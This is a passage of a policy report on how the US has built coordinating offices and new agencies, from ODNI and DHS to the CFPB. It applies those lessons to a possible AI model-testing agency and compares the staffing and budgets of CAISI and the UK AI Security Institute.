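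The directors did better at changing how people worked. From 2007, officers in most of the agencies needed a posting outside their own agency before they could reach senior rank. Hersman wants this kind of joint duty for AI threats. It made agencies change their own promotion rules, which they would probably not have done on their own. It helped that the 2004 act required the director to do this and that nobody lost a job or a budget.

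The National Counterterrorism Center, which belongs to the director's office, differs in that it does much of its work itself. Its analysts come from many agencies and can see reports from all of them, and it keeps the central database of suspected terrorists. On Christmas Day 2009 a Nigerian passenger, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, nearly blew up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria weeks earlier, and the government held other reports that pointed to him. The Senate Intelligence Committee found 14 points of failure, several of them at the center. The center's analysts had access to the reports, but no team was clearly responsible for following up every lead.

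In *Spying Blind* (2007), Zegart counted 340 recommendations for reforming intelligence and counterterrorism that official inquiries had made in the decade before September 11. The agencies had fully carried out 35 of them. The inquiries had prestige and good evidence but no power to make agencies act, so a coordinator who can only advise should probably expect a similar response.

Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that the Commission had blamed the way intelligence was organised for a failure that no structure can reliably prevent. He thought a strong director would suppress useful disagreement among agencies and add a layer of officials between the analysts and the president. His concern about giving a director more power is compatible with Zegart's count, which points to the danger of powerless coordinators.

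### The director's staff, and what happened to it

The extra layer Posner described soon appeared. The Commission had expected a staff of several hundred, but The Washington Times (2020) reported that the director's office had between 1,700 and 2,000 people. The office said its size had been steady since 2005. If so, it was large from the start rather than growing slowly out of a small coordinating staff.

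The Counterterrorism Center accounts for much of this. It had about 1,000 of the office's people in 2020, twice as many as ten years earlier. Without it, the office would have had 700 to 1,000, still more than the Commission had in mind. A coordinating body needs more staff when it is also given work to carry out itself, so a small testing office that starts with 60 people and then acquires a laboratory will soon have far more.

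The cuts began in 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, called her office bloated, and ODNI (2025) announced a reduction of more than 40 per cent by the end of that September, saving over $700 million a year. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) put the reduction at about 35 per cent, based on a fall from just under 2,000 people to around 1,500 that had already happened and a planned cut of another 200.

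The next round of cuts came under Bill Pulte, a mortgage regulator with no national security experience whom Trump made acting director in June 2026. The office had about 1,300 people by mid-June. By late July it was little more than half its January 2025 size, according to *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The article relied on congressional aides because the exact figure is classified. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff (Suciu, 2026).

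Many of these people were detailees, which made the office easy to shrink. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reports that in one early round, Pulte fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source told CBS that they had no tasks or only outdated ones. That may be true of some, but a new head could send busy detailees back in the same way. If a president uses borrowed staff to set up an office in weeks, a later president can empty it almost as quickly.

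The National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views on subjects such as China and Russia, lost about 20 people in the cuts, including senior officers, while the Counterterrorism Center was largely spared. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not explain the difference. Congress gave the center its job by law, and a president who cut it would be blamed for the next attack. A body that writes joint assessments has fewer defenders, particularly when a president dislikes them. Combining the results of several agencies' model tests is closer to the council's work than to the center's.

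Jay Clayton, the current director, took office in August 2026. He wants to restore traditional functions such as coordinating the 18 intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times report cited in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). Clayton has fired or reassigned several more officials in the process.

### The National Cyber Director

Congress tried to give the National Cyber Director both a place in the White House, which Ridge had, and a basis in statute, which he lacked. Before then, responsibility for cybersecurity was scattered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the plan for carrying out the 2018 cyber strategy contained 191 activities, and that ten bodies led or shared the lead on the 35 most important. The National Security Council staff was supposed to coordinate those 35.

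A defence act that became law in January 2021 created the new post, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) sets out its powers. The director is the president's principal adviser on cyber policy, monitors how agencies carry out the national strategy, and reviews their budget proposals each year. If a proposal doesn't fit the strategy, the director can tell the agency's head, who can submit it anyway. Ridge had a similar power over budgets, but the director's has a firmer legal basis.

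Congress also failed to fund the office at first. The first director, Chris Inglis, took up the post in July 2021 but had to wait until November for an appropriation of $21 million. In 2023 the office produced a strategy and then a plan that assigned each task to an agency and set a deadline for it. This was a clear improvement on leaving agencies to organise themselves.

It is harder to tell whether the country became safer. GAO found that the two documents lacked measures of results and did not fully describe resources and costs. The office's staff answered that measuring results was not yet realistic. GAO disagreed, noting that the Treasury was already collecting figures on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Those figures totaled about $886 million for 2021. Three of GAO's priority recommendations to the office were still open in September 2025, according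 to its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025).

The office had influence over AI in 2026. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that it helped shape the June executive order, and that its director, Sean Cairncross, held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders after the June export controls. But this influence depended heavily on his standing with the president. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he lost favour as he clashed with other officials over AI security.

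Cairncross left in November 2026, and accounts differ on why. Isenstadt and Curi say he left amicably and did not want to serve two more years. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relays a report that Stephen Miller, a senior Trump aide, had pushed for him to leave because Miller thought he lacked the credentials. The office's head of policy had already left in June and later joined OpenAI. Losing one expert harms an office of a few dozen people much more than it harms the NSA.

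Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next director of the cyber office. Sabin (2026) reports in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that the office has shrunk during Trump's second term, and that Clayton is also doing the director's job until the Senate confirms Davies. Clayton therefore runs the intelligence director's office, the cyber office and the Super Intelligence Force at the same time.

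This gives Clayton an unusual set of powers over the agencies that test models. Clayton helps set the NSA's budget as intelligence director and can review CISA's as acting cyber director. Neither post brings authority over the Commerce Department's testing centre, and Clayton may hold both only until the Senate votes on Davies. With three demanding jobs, Clayton will also have little time for any particular model.

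### Which powers went with success

The table separates the Counterterrorism Center from its parent office because their powers and their fortunes differ.

| | Budget power | Control of staff | Right to information | Presidential backing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Group | None at first, then control of money from three departments | On loan at first | Broad access to departments' intelligence | Truman created it but left disputes to his secretaries | The CIA, 1947 |
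| Office of Homeland Security | Review and advice | A small White House staff, with detailees | Threats inside the country, by executive order | Strong, but not against the cabinet | A new department, with a White House staff alongside |
| Director of National Intelligence | Draws up the national intelligence budget; can move small sums | Many detailees; a say over some agency heads | Nearly all intelligence, by statute | Uneven | Deep cuts from 2025 |
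| National Counterterrorism Center | Through the director's office | Over 1,000 people at its peak | Nearly all terrorism intelligence, by statute | Steadier | Still working, with little damage from the 2026 cuts |
| National Cyber Director | Review and advice | A few dozen people | Monitors agencies' progress | Depended on the director's standing | An acting director since November 2026 |

Control of money is the factor most likely to have made a difference, at least in getting work done. The Central Intelligence Group expanded quickly once Vandenberg could spend without asking three departments each time. But Vandenberg was also a more forceful director than Souers, and he took over a ready-made spy service in the same period, so money doesn't explain all of the growth. A much larger budget also didn't help Blair in his dispute with the CIA over status. A testing coordinator would usually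 be asking for a week of somebody's time, and it is easier to pay an agency for that than to pay it to give up authority.

Presidential backing mattered in every case, but no coordinator could count on still having it in later disputes. Ridge had more of it than almost any coordinator could expect, and he still lost to the cabinet. It worked best where the president had already decided the issue, as Bush had on homeland security spending. A president who wants a coordinator to succeed would do well to settle the likely disputes in writing before an agency has a particular model to argue about.

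All of these bodies had some right to information, so that right explains little of the difference in their records. The Detroit case suggests that a coordinator also needs staff clearly assigned to read what arrives and request what is missing. The evidence on control of staff is less favorable to a small office. The Counterterrorism Center, which survived the recent cuts best, is large and does its own analysis. The Central Intelligence Group also became secure by turning into something other than a coordinator.

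Four cases can't establish much more than this. Each office received several powers at once, which makes it hard to judge any one of them separately, and all four offices worked on national security. None had a veto over other agencies' budgets, so the cases can't show how well a veto would work. They are more useful for ruling out simple claims. Ridge's year shows that access to the president is not always enough, and Blair's defeat shows the same about statutory authority.

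### Five companies and thirty days

Model testing is a much smaller problem than intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates 18 agencies that watch the whole world every day. The Washington Times put their spending at $60 billion a year. The testing coordinator in the earlier example had 15 models a year from five companies and $15 million to spend on other agencies' time, or $1 million per model. It could agree with each agency in January how many staff to reserve and what they would test. Ridge could not have planned other agencies' work this way because it kept changing.

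The 30-day testing window makes the coordinator's job harder. Blair and Panetta argued for months about who would represent American intelligence abroad, and Inglis waited about four months for money. Such delays are normal in government, but either would outlast the testing window. Referring disputes to the secretaries, as the Central Intelligence Group did, would work only if they had to answer within a day or two.

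Another difference is that the four offices mostly needed things from other parts of the government, which a president could in principle order to cooperate. A testing coordinator also needs models from developers, who can refuse to provide them. A developer that disliked a finding could appeal directly to the White House, much as Amazon's chief executive went to the Treasury in June. Ridge had to compete with cabinet secretaries for the president's attention, and a testing coordinator might also have to compete with Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

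On the other hand, outsiders could judge this coordinator's performance much sooner. If three agencies each owed it one report on each of 15 models, there would be 45 deadlines in its first year. Congress could see how many each agency had met, even if the reports stayed secret.

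## What it takes to build a large agency: Homeland Security, the EPA and the CFPB

Sceptics expect a large new agency to spend its first year finding offices, hiring managers and setting up a payroll. A coordinating office with 45 deadlines in that year would at least have started work. Sceptics also worry that experts in the units the agency takes over would have to learn new rules and satisfy new managers while companies kept releasing models.

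Three American agencies provide a test of both fears. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) combined 22 existing agencies in 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also consisted mainly of older programmes when it opened in 1970, but it was much smaller and soon had new laws to enforce. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices loans, credit cards and other financial products, took over duties from seven regulators in 2011 and planned to hire most of its staff itself.

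All three opened within about a year of the decision to create them. But an agency formed by merging existing offices can open just by renaming them, so the opening date is a poor measure of what it takes to build one. It is more useful to ask when the agency could do its main job, and what happened in the meantime to the work it inherited.

### Twenty-two agencies in three months

President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, and most of the agencies it combined moved into the new department on 1 March 2003. They brought more than 170,000 employees, including border inspectors and the staff of the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states after disasters. The department could open so fast because most of these people kept doing the same jobs.

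Making the 22 agencies work as one department took far longer. In 2003 the GAO put the merger on its high-risk list, which it uses to warn Congress about the parts of government most exposed to waste and mismanagement. According to *DHS Management*, a GAO summary, several of the agencies had major management problems before they joined. Ten years later, the GAO found considerable progress towards a single department and narrowed its concern to purchasing, computing, finance and personnel, according to HSToday. Computing and finance were still on the list when Currie (2025) briefed a House subcommittee for the GAO in *Department of Homeland Security*.

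The department's finances show how slow this can be. In 2010 the department agreed with the GAO on eight goals for managing its money. GAO found that by 2024 it had met two of them, obtaining a clean audit and doing so two years running. GAO (2023) reported that the Coast Guard's new financial system, part of a $510 million modernisation, was not working as expected. GAO's *Homeland Security* describes duplicate personnel systems and paper records that the department had been trying to replace since 2003.

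An agency can guard the border well with a poor accounting system, and auditors find most fault with the things they can count. Many of the old systems would have needed replacing even without the merger, but the merger also required the replacements to work together, which was harder.

Morale has also been poor. In the 2019 survey of federal staff, the department scored 62 out of 100 for engagement, six points below the government average. Poorly paid airport screeners lowered the score. But the Coast Guard and the citizenship service, which were also part of the merger, scored above the government average, so the merger can't be the whole explanation.

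Congress merged the agencies without merging its own committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the department and recommended having just one in each chamber. Few chairs wanted to give up authority over such an important subject, and counts in the following decade passed 100. The committees for commerce, energy, intelligence, homeland security and the armed services could easily all claim authority over an AI agency. The FRONTIER Act has already gone to two committees in the House alone.

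### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The most serious charge against the department is that it weakened FEMA just before one of the worst disasters in American history. When Bush proposed the merger, The Nation's *Bush's New Dept* pointed out that FEMA spent most of its resources on hurricanes, floods and similar disasters, and asked what would happen to that work in a department devoted to terrorism.

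FEMA had been independent, and in the 1990s its director had a seat in the cabinet. Inside DHS, the director reported to a secretary who also ran many other agencies. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, moved grants that help states prepare for disasters to another part of the department. Michael Brown, then FEMA's director, warned Ridge in 2003 that this would cut the agency off from its core work and damage its relations with state officials. FEMA also had many unfilled jobs. In 2004 it simulated a hurricane flooding New Orleans, then postponed a follow-up workshop because it couldn't find the travel money.

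Katrina reached the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed well over a thousand people. Under the department's new response plan, the Secretary of Homeland Security, by then Michael Chertoff, could speed up federal help by declaring an "incident of national significance". He did so on the evening of 30 August. Brown later told senators that he had dealt directly with the White House because going through the department would have wasted time. Brown had an obvious interest in blaming the department, but the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also blames extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight.

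The merger was only one cause. The levees failed, state and city officials made serious mistakes, and Brown had little experience of disasters before joining FEMA. Perrow (2006) recalls in *The Disaster after 9/11* that FEMA was itself created by a merger under President Carter. It responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, even though it was still independent, then improved greatly under a director who had run a state emergency service. When Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, FEMA did much better than in 2005, although it was still part of DHS.

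Between those two storms, Congress revised the merger with a 2006 law that returned the preparedness work to FEMA, barred the secretary from moving the agency's functions elsewhere, and let its head advise the president directly during a disaster. Congress could have included these terms in the 2002 act. A law that moved an existing testing team into an AI agency could likewise protect the team's staff and equipment from the start.

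### What the department's defenders can point to

Defenders of the merger have a good example in the inspections at airports and land crossings. Before 2003, a traveller might meet a customs officer from the Treasury, an immigration inspector from the Justice Department and a plant inspector from Agriculture. The merger put all three jobs in one border agency, which Ridge had failed to achieve from the White House. But in a 2006 GAO survey, most of the inspectors who had come from Agriculture said they were doing fewer inspections than before the merger.

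The department can also pool its components' purchasing. According to Currie, it put $18 billion of purchases through a shared system in 2023 and recorded savings of $502 million, or a little under 3 per cent. These savings are useful but would hardly justify a merger. According to the same testimony, the department also had a share in $19.5 billion of financial benefits from following the GAO's recommendations, but separate agencies could have made some of those savings too.

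In an article excerpted by Bunk, John Magaw, who founded the airport screening agency, called the Department of Homeland Security "a walking nightmare from the very beginning". Magaw had left before the department opened, so he was judging its design more than reporting from inside. Twenty years of audits support a milder verdict. The department worked from the first day as a collection of agencies, but it took about ten years to become a passable whole and did some of its worst damage in the first three years.

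### Why Congress merges agencies after a shock

Bush opposed a new department for months, then proposed one bigger than any plan in circulation. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, give two reasons. After September 11, Congress seemed likely to create a department anyway, and Bush did not want to be on the losing side of a major vote. More importantly, they argue, the merger helped him with domestic aims unrelated to terrorism.

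Suppose an agency spends its whole $100 million budget on boating safety and marine pollution. The president moves it into a new department and makes it responsible for port security too, but gives it no more money. If port security takes $30 million, only $70 million is left for the older work, even though nobody voted to cut it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that Bush achieved these aims at the expense of homeland security itself. They see a similar wish for presidential control behind Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Carter's Energy Department.

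Cuellar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, reports that budget pressure and new missions constrained the Coast Guard's regulatory work, as a bipartisan group of legislators had predicted when they tried to keep it out of the department. In 2004 the GAO found that the Coast Guard was spending fewer ship and aircraft hours on several older missions, but its results on most of them had not clearly worsened. The evidence that older work lost resources is therefore stronger than the evidence that Bush intended this. Much of the shift would have happened after September 11 however the agencies were organised.

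Legislators also have reasons to favor a new department after a shock, because voters want to see action and a department is more visible than a better procedure for sharing reports. The problems it creates appear years later, when many of the legislators who voted for it have left office. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models was a much smaller shock, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that followed. After a serious attack using AI, Congress might pass a law within weeks, probably based on whatever draft already existed. Anyone who wants to avoid another DHS should check whether that draft adds money along with duties, and whether it moves agencies that have little to do with testing models.

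### The EPA and the small council beside it

The Nixon administration set up both a coordinating body and an operating agency in 1970. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January, created the Council on Environmental Quality. The council had three members and a staff of a few dozen in the Executive Office of the President. In July Nixon sent Congress a plan for the EPA, which opened on 2 December.

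Nixon told Congress that the country needed both a council to advise on broad policy and coordinate the departments, and an agency to set and enforce pollution standards. A White House council was too small to monitor rivers and smokestacks, and an agency with its own programmes could not easily settle disputes between other departments impartially. The EPA also took work away from departments with conflicting aims. The Agriculture Department, for example, had been registering pesticides while helping farmers to grow more with them. The Commerce Department faces a similar complaint, that it both tests AI models and promotes American exports.

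The EPA was also formed by merging units from Interior, Agriculture, the health department and elsewhere. In its first year it had about 5,700 employees and a budget of about $1.3 billion, much of it for sewage works. Yet it acted quickly. Within two weeks its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had given Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit six months to stop breaking water-quality rules. By the end of April 1971 the agency had issued national air standards for six pollutants.

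The EPA could do this because its air scientists arrived with years of research, and because the Clean Air Act of December 1970 gave it strong new powers and very short deadlines. Ruckelshaus also put off some of the merging. The panel that designed the EPA had wanted it to treat pollution as one problem, since a filter that cleans the smoke from a chimney may leave a toxic sludge to bury. But merging everything at once would have slowed the first rules, so the air and water programmes kept separate offices, which they still have. An AI agency would face the same choice if it inherited one team that tests for hacking and another that tests for biological weapons.

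The council's main tool was the environmental impact statement. The 1970 act requires federal agencies to study the likely damage from a project, such as a dam, before deciding whether to build it. The council wrote guidelines for these studies, and agencies produced well over a thousand in 1971, partly because citizens could sue an agency that skipped one. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case that year, an appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission could not treat the requirement as a formality.

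The law placed a duty on every agency and let outsiders enforce it, so the council did not need to win the president's support each time. Ridge never had such a law. This method would be hard for an AI coordinator to copy exactly, because citizens can't sue over a classified test they have never heard of. Congress could instead have an inspector general with the right clearances check that each agency had delivered its findings on time.

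The two bodies also complement each other. The EPA reviews other agencies' impact statements and can refer a bad one to the council, so the large body supplies the technical staff and the small one tries to settle the dispute. Agencies have made such referrals only a few dozen times in half a century. The threat of referral may usually be enough, or agencies may prefer to avoid a public quarrel.

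Both bodies have survived, but the council has faced more serious threats. Ronald Reagan dismissed its staff in 1981 and kept only a fraction of the posts. Bill Clinton tried to abolish it in 1993, and Congress refused. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the binding rules on impact statements that the council had issued since the 1970s. The EPA also shrank under Reagan, from about 13,000 employees to fewer than 11,000 by 1983, but it recovered within a few years.

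A president could not create an AI agency today the way Nixon created the EPA. Nixon used a reorganisation plan, which under the law at the time took effect unless the House or the Senate voted against it. Presidents' authority to use such plans lapsed in 1984.

### A year to open the CFPB

The CFPB is closer to what an AI agency would be. President Obama signed the law creating it on 21 July 2010, after a financial crisis in which several regulators had shared the job of protecting borrowers and none had made it a priority. Elizabeth Warren, who led the bureau's setup, praised the law in a CFPB report (2011) for creating "a single point of accountability". The bureau opened exactly one year after the signing.

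The CFPB used the year fairly well. The Treasury had commissioned a study of how to start an agency two months before the law passed. The bureau had its own hiring and pay system running by February 2011, according to the CFPB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2011). It borrowed the Treasury's accounting service and email, and planned to use another regulator's database for its inspections until it could build its own.

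A week before the CFPB opened, *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011), by the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General, found the bureau's plans appropriate but its staff incomplete. The bureau had filled 19 of 35 posts at the level of assistant director. It had offered transfers to 349 people at other regulators, and by the end of June 172 had accepted and some had yet to reply. It aimed to have more than 1,200 employees by the end of 2012. In a summary, the Federal Reserve OIG (2011) noted that the bureau would at first handle complaints only about credit cards.

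The CFPB's largest delay came from the Senate, where Republicans refused to confirm any director unless Congress first weakened the bureau. Without a director, the Treasury Secretary could use the powers the bureau inherited from older regulators but not most of its new ones, such as supervising payday lenders and other firms that are not banks. Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away, almost 18 months after signing the law. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013.

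Three years after opening, the bureau was inspecting firms across the country from four regional offices. A 2014 evaluation quoted in beSpacific's *The CFPB Can Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Its Supervisory Activities* praised the bureau's progress but found that it needed to finish its reports sooner. A bank can keep trading while it waits for a report, but an AI company in a 30-day testing window would learn of problems too late to fix them.

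### Merging old units or hiring new people

The Transportation Security Administration is an even clearer example of an agency that started nearly from nothing. Congress created it in November 2001 and gave it a year to replace private screeners at more than 400 airports. It hired about 55,000 people and met the deadline, but the bill for the main recruiting contract rose from $104 million to $741 million. A new agency can evidently grow very fast if Congress doesn't limit the cost and if recruits can learn the job in a few weeks, as screeners could. Learning to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen usually takes years.

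| Agency | From decision to opening | What it started with | Main power in use | What lagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 5 months | Existing programmes, about 5,700 staff | About 5 months after opening | Joining up the air and water programmes |
| Airport screening | 12 months to take over the airports | Almost nothing | At once | Control of costs |
| DHS | 3 months | 22 agencies, more than 170,000 staff | At once, in the separate agencies | Finance and computing, for over 20 years |
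| CFPB | 12 months | Duties from seven regulators, mostly new staff | About 6 months after opening | A director, then timely reports |

Mergers and new agencies are slow in different ways. A merger keeps existing work going but can damage it, as happened at FEMA, and its managers spend years on systems that outsiders never see. A new agency has little existing work to damage, but it takes time to start doing anything.

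An AI agency that took over only the Commerce Department's testing centre and hired the rest of its staff would be almost entirely new. If Congress also moved in the model testers from the NSA, CISA and the weapons laboratories, the agency would be a merger like DHS, though smaller, with the same risk to the work it took over.

If Congress passed a law creating the agency on 1 July 2027 and the agency kept to the CFPB's timetable, it would open in July 2028 and have its full powers that December. At the earlier example's rate of 15 frontier models a year, 15 would come out before the agency opened and about seven more before it could use all its powers.

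Money would be a smaller problem. The CFPB expected to spend about $143 million in fiscal 2011, before it was fully open, and $329 million in fiscal 2012. The 2012 figure works out to roughly $275,000 for each of its 1,200 planned employees. At that rate, a 300-person AI agency would cost about $82 million a year in 2012 prices, and well over $100 million in today's. That excludes specialist salaries and the isolated computing site that the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

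Congress could write the law to close much of the gap. It could keep the Commerce centre testing until the day of transfer, lend the new agency a payroll and accounts office, and give an acting head every power from the start. Giving the acting head full powers would cost nothing, and the CFPB's experience suggests it could save six months. Senators may still want to leave that provision out, because it would reduce the pressure on a president to nominate someone the Senate will accept.

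### What a statute has protected since 2025

Supporters of a new agency rely on a statute to preserve it under a president who dislikes it. The CFPB has been a test of that since February 2025, when Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, its acting head.

The bureau's new leaders stopped most of its work and tried to dismiss most of its staff. KUOW's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* quotes their argument that about 200 employees could carry out all the bureau's legal duties. The staff union sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge blocked the mass firings. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports that an appeals panel sided with the administration in August 2025 but delayed the effect of its ruling, and that in December the full court threw out the ruling and agreed to rehear the case.

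The administration then tried to cut off the bureau's funding. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget because its founders wanted to protect it from hostile appropriators. Vought's lawyers argued that the Fed had no funds to give because it was running at a loss. A judge rejected this argument on 30 December 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). In March 2026 a second judge called the manoeuvre a "transparent attempt" to close the bureau (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules*, 2026).

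Congress did more lasting harm in July 2025, when it cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 per cent of a measure of the Fed's expenses to 6.5 per cent. The cap for 2026 came to $466.8 million, less than the $526.4 million that salaries and benefits alone had taken from the previous year's budget. Judges can order an agency to ask for its money, but they can't raise the cap. Poulos and others want to protect an AI agency with dedicated funding, but that protection is likely to last only until a majority in Congress wants to end it.

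In a March 2026 memo, the CFPB's deputy director proposed a revised plan to keep 556 employees (Gradler, 2026, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*). The plan shows what the administration thought the law still required. The bureau had 1,174 employees at the time, and 1,723 authorised posts a year earlier.

| | Authorised posts, 2025 | In post, 2026 | To be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of firms | 523 | 350 | 77 |
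| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Complaints and financial education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
| Research and rules | 228 | 142 | 125 |

The cuts follow the wording of the statute. It requires a complaints system with a telephone number, a website and a database, so the complaints division would keep most of its people. It also requires the bureau to enforce consumer law but sets no number of cases, so enforcement would lose four-fifths of its posts. The law also provides for an office for the inclusion of women and minorities. Gradler calculates that one employee could do the work the law requires of that office, and allows a second as a cushion.

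In June the appeals court refused to let these cuts go ahead immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July the bureau and the union agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared committee 13 to 11 in September. If confirmed, he would decide whether to revive the cuts (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

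So the statute has kept the CFPB in existence, with more than a thousand employees in early 2026, even though the president wanted to abolish it, but it has not kept the bureau working. According to Banking Dive's report on the GAO's findings, the bureau has dropped at least half of its enforcement cases. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (Sweet, 2026) describes it as largely inoperable since Trump's return. The EPA, which has dozens of laws to carry out, shrank from about 16,000 employees to about 12,400 in the first half of 2025.

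That is still better protection than a memorandum gives a coordinating office. But if an AI law only told an agency to "maintain a testing programme", a hostile head could comply with a staff of two. A duty to test every covered model before release, and to send the results to named committees by a fixed day, would be much harder to meet without staff. It would also give a court something definite to enforce, if Congress had funded the tests.

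## Where the expert testers would come from

Money for tests is of little use without experts to run them. A coordinating office has to borrow those experts from agencies that also need them, while a new agency has to compete for them with AI companies that pay far more. Few governments employ many such experts. Britain has gone furthest in hiring them, so its AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison for CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

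### CAISSI and its British counterpart

CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Most are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists. According to Transformer, they are some of the strongest technical people in Washington and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

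The British AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. It has £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after release and studies how to fix the problems it finds.

Journalists and think tanks disagree about how much more funding the British institute has than CAISSI. In July 2026 Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISSI's. In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The America First Policy Institute puts the difference at more than tenfold. The figures are easier to reconcile in a single currency. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to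 guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate £66 million is about $89 million.

| British money | American money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $89 million a year | $15 million: the 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | 5.9 |
| $89 million a year | $10 million: the appropriation alone | 8.9 |
| Over $330 million committed in total | $30 million received in total | 11 |
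| $89 million a year | $27 million: the president's request for 2027 | 3.3 |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems and normally requires repayment within five years. By November 2025 NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, had received almost 60 per cent of the $10 million and repaid 20 per cent, according to Egan, Michaels and Withers in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They could not tell which account the repayments came from. If they came from CAISSI's own budget, the loan has only moved money from later years to earlier ones. The $10 million appropriation is therefore the better guide to what CAISSI can count on, and the British budget is nearly nine times that amount.

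The gap may soon widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute an additional £120 million but gives no timeframe. Spread over three years, the money would raise the annual budget to £106 million, or about 14 times CAISSI's appropriation.

### Why the British findings are the ones people see

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" describing the tests the model went through. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found.

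A system card contains only what a developer is willing and able to publish, so CAISSI may have found flaws that the cards don't mention. In June, the month Fable 5 came out, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its own assessments. Developers may have left its findings out for the same reason, or CAISSI may have passed them on in confidence. The cards are good evidence that the British institute finds real flaws and weaker evidence that CAISSI doesn't.

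Money matters more than access to models, which probably explains little of the difference. CAISSI has agreements with five leading developers, and its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's blocked model days before it went offline. But the British institute can afford separate work on hacking, safeguards, loss of control and the manipulation of users, while CAISSI's two dozen people also write standards, assess Chinese models and answer requests from the intelligence agencies.

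Continuity matters too, but it takes more than keeping the same director. CAISSI has had several directors in a year, but the British institute has also changed leaders. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director, and by November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were writing as its directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The British institute's work continued, perhaps because it has funding commitments for years ahead, whereas CAISSI depends on each year's appropriation.

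Politicians also treat the two bodies' findings differently. The directors' letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A bigger budget would let CAISSI find more flaws, but it wouldn't make the White House allow CAISSI to publish them.

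Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of the institute, which already has an agreement with CAISSI to share research and testing. Borrowing British expertise would be cheap, but the arrangement would be fragile because the June licence requirement for foreign users of Fable 5, as written, also covered British government testers.

Britain's record supports part of each side's case. Its AI institute has a large permanent staff, as supporters of a new agency want. But it built up that staff as part of an existing department, without a licensing law or any power to block a model.

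### What CAISSI's existing tasks would cost

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a long list of tasks, from testing whether models could help with biological weapons to holding meetings on good testing practice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that a centre able to do everything on the list would cost $84 million a year, and that the smallest version it thought worth having would cost $26 million.

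| Task | Cost a year in the $84 million version | What the $26 million version would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | Joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; hackathons |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Most work beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Follow AI progress and run the tests | $13.7 million | Frequent testing on a wide range of risks; most help for a planned centre where companies would report AI attacks |
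| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | AI-specific rules for responding to incidents; protection of developers' secrets |
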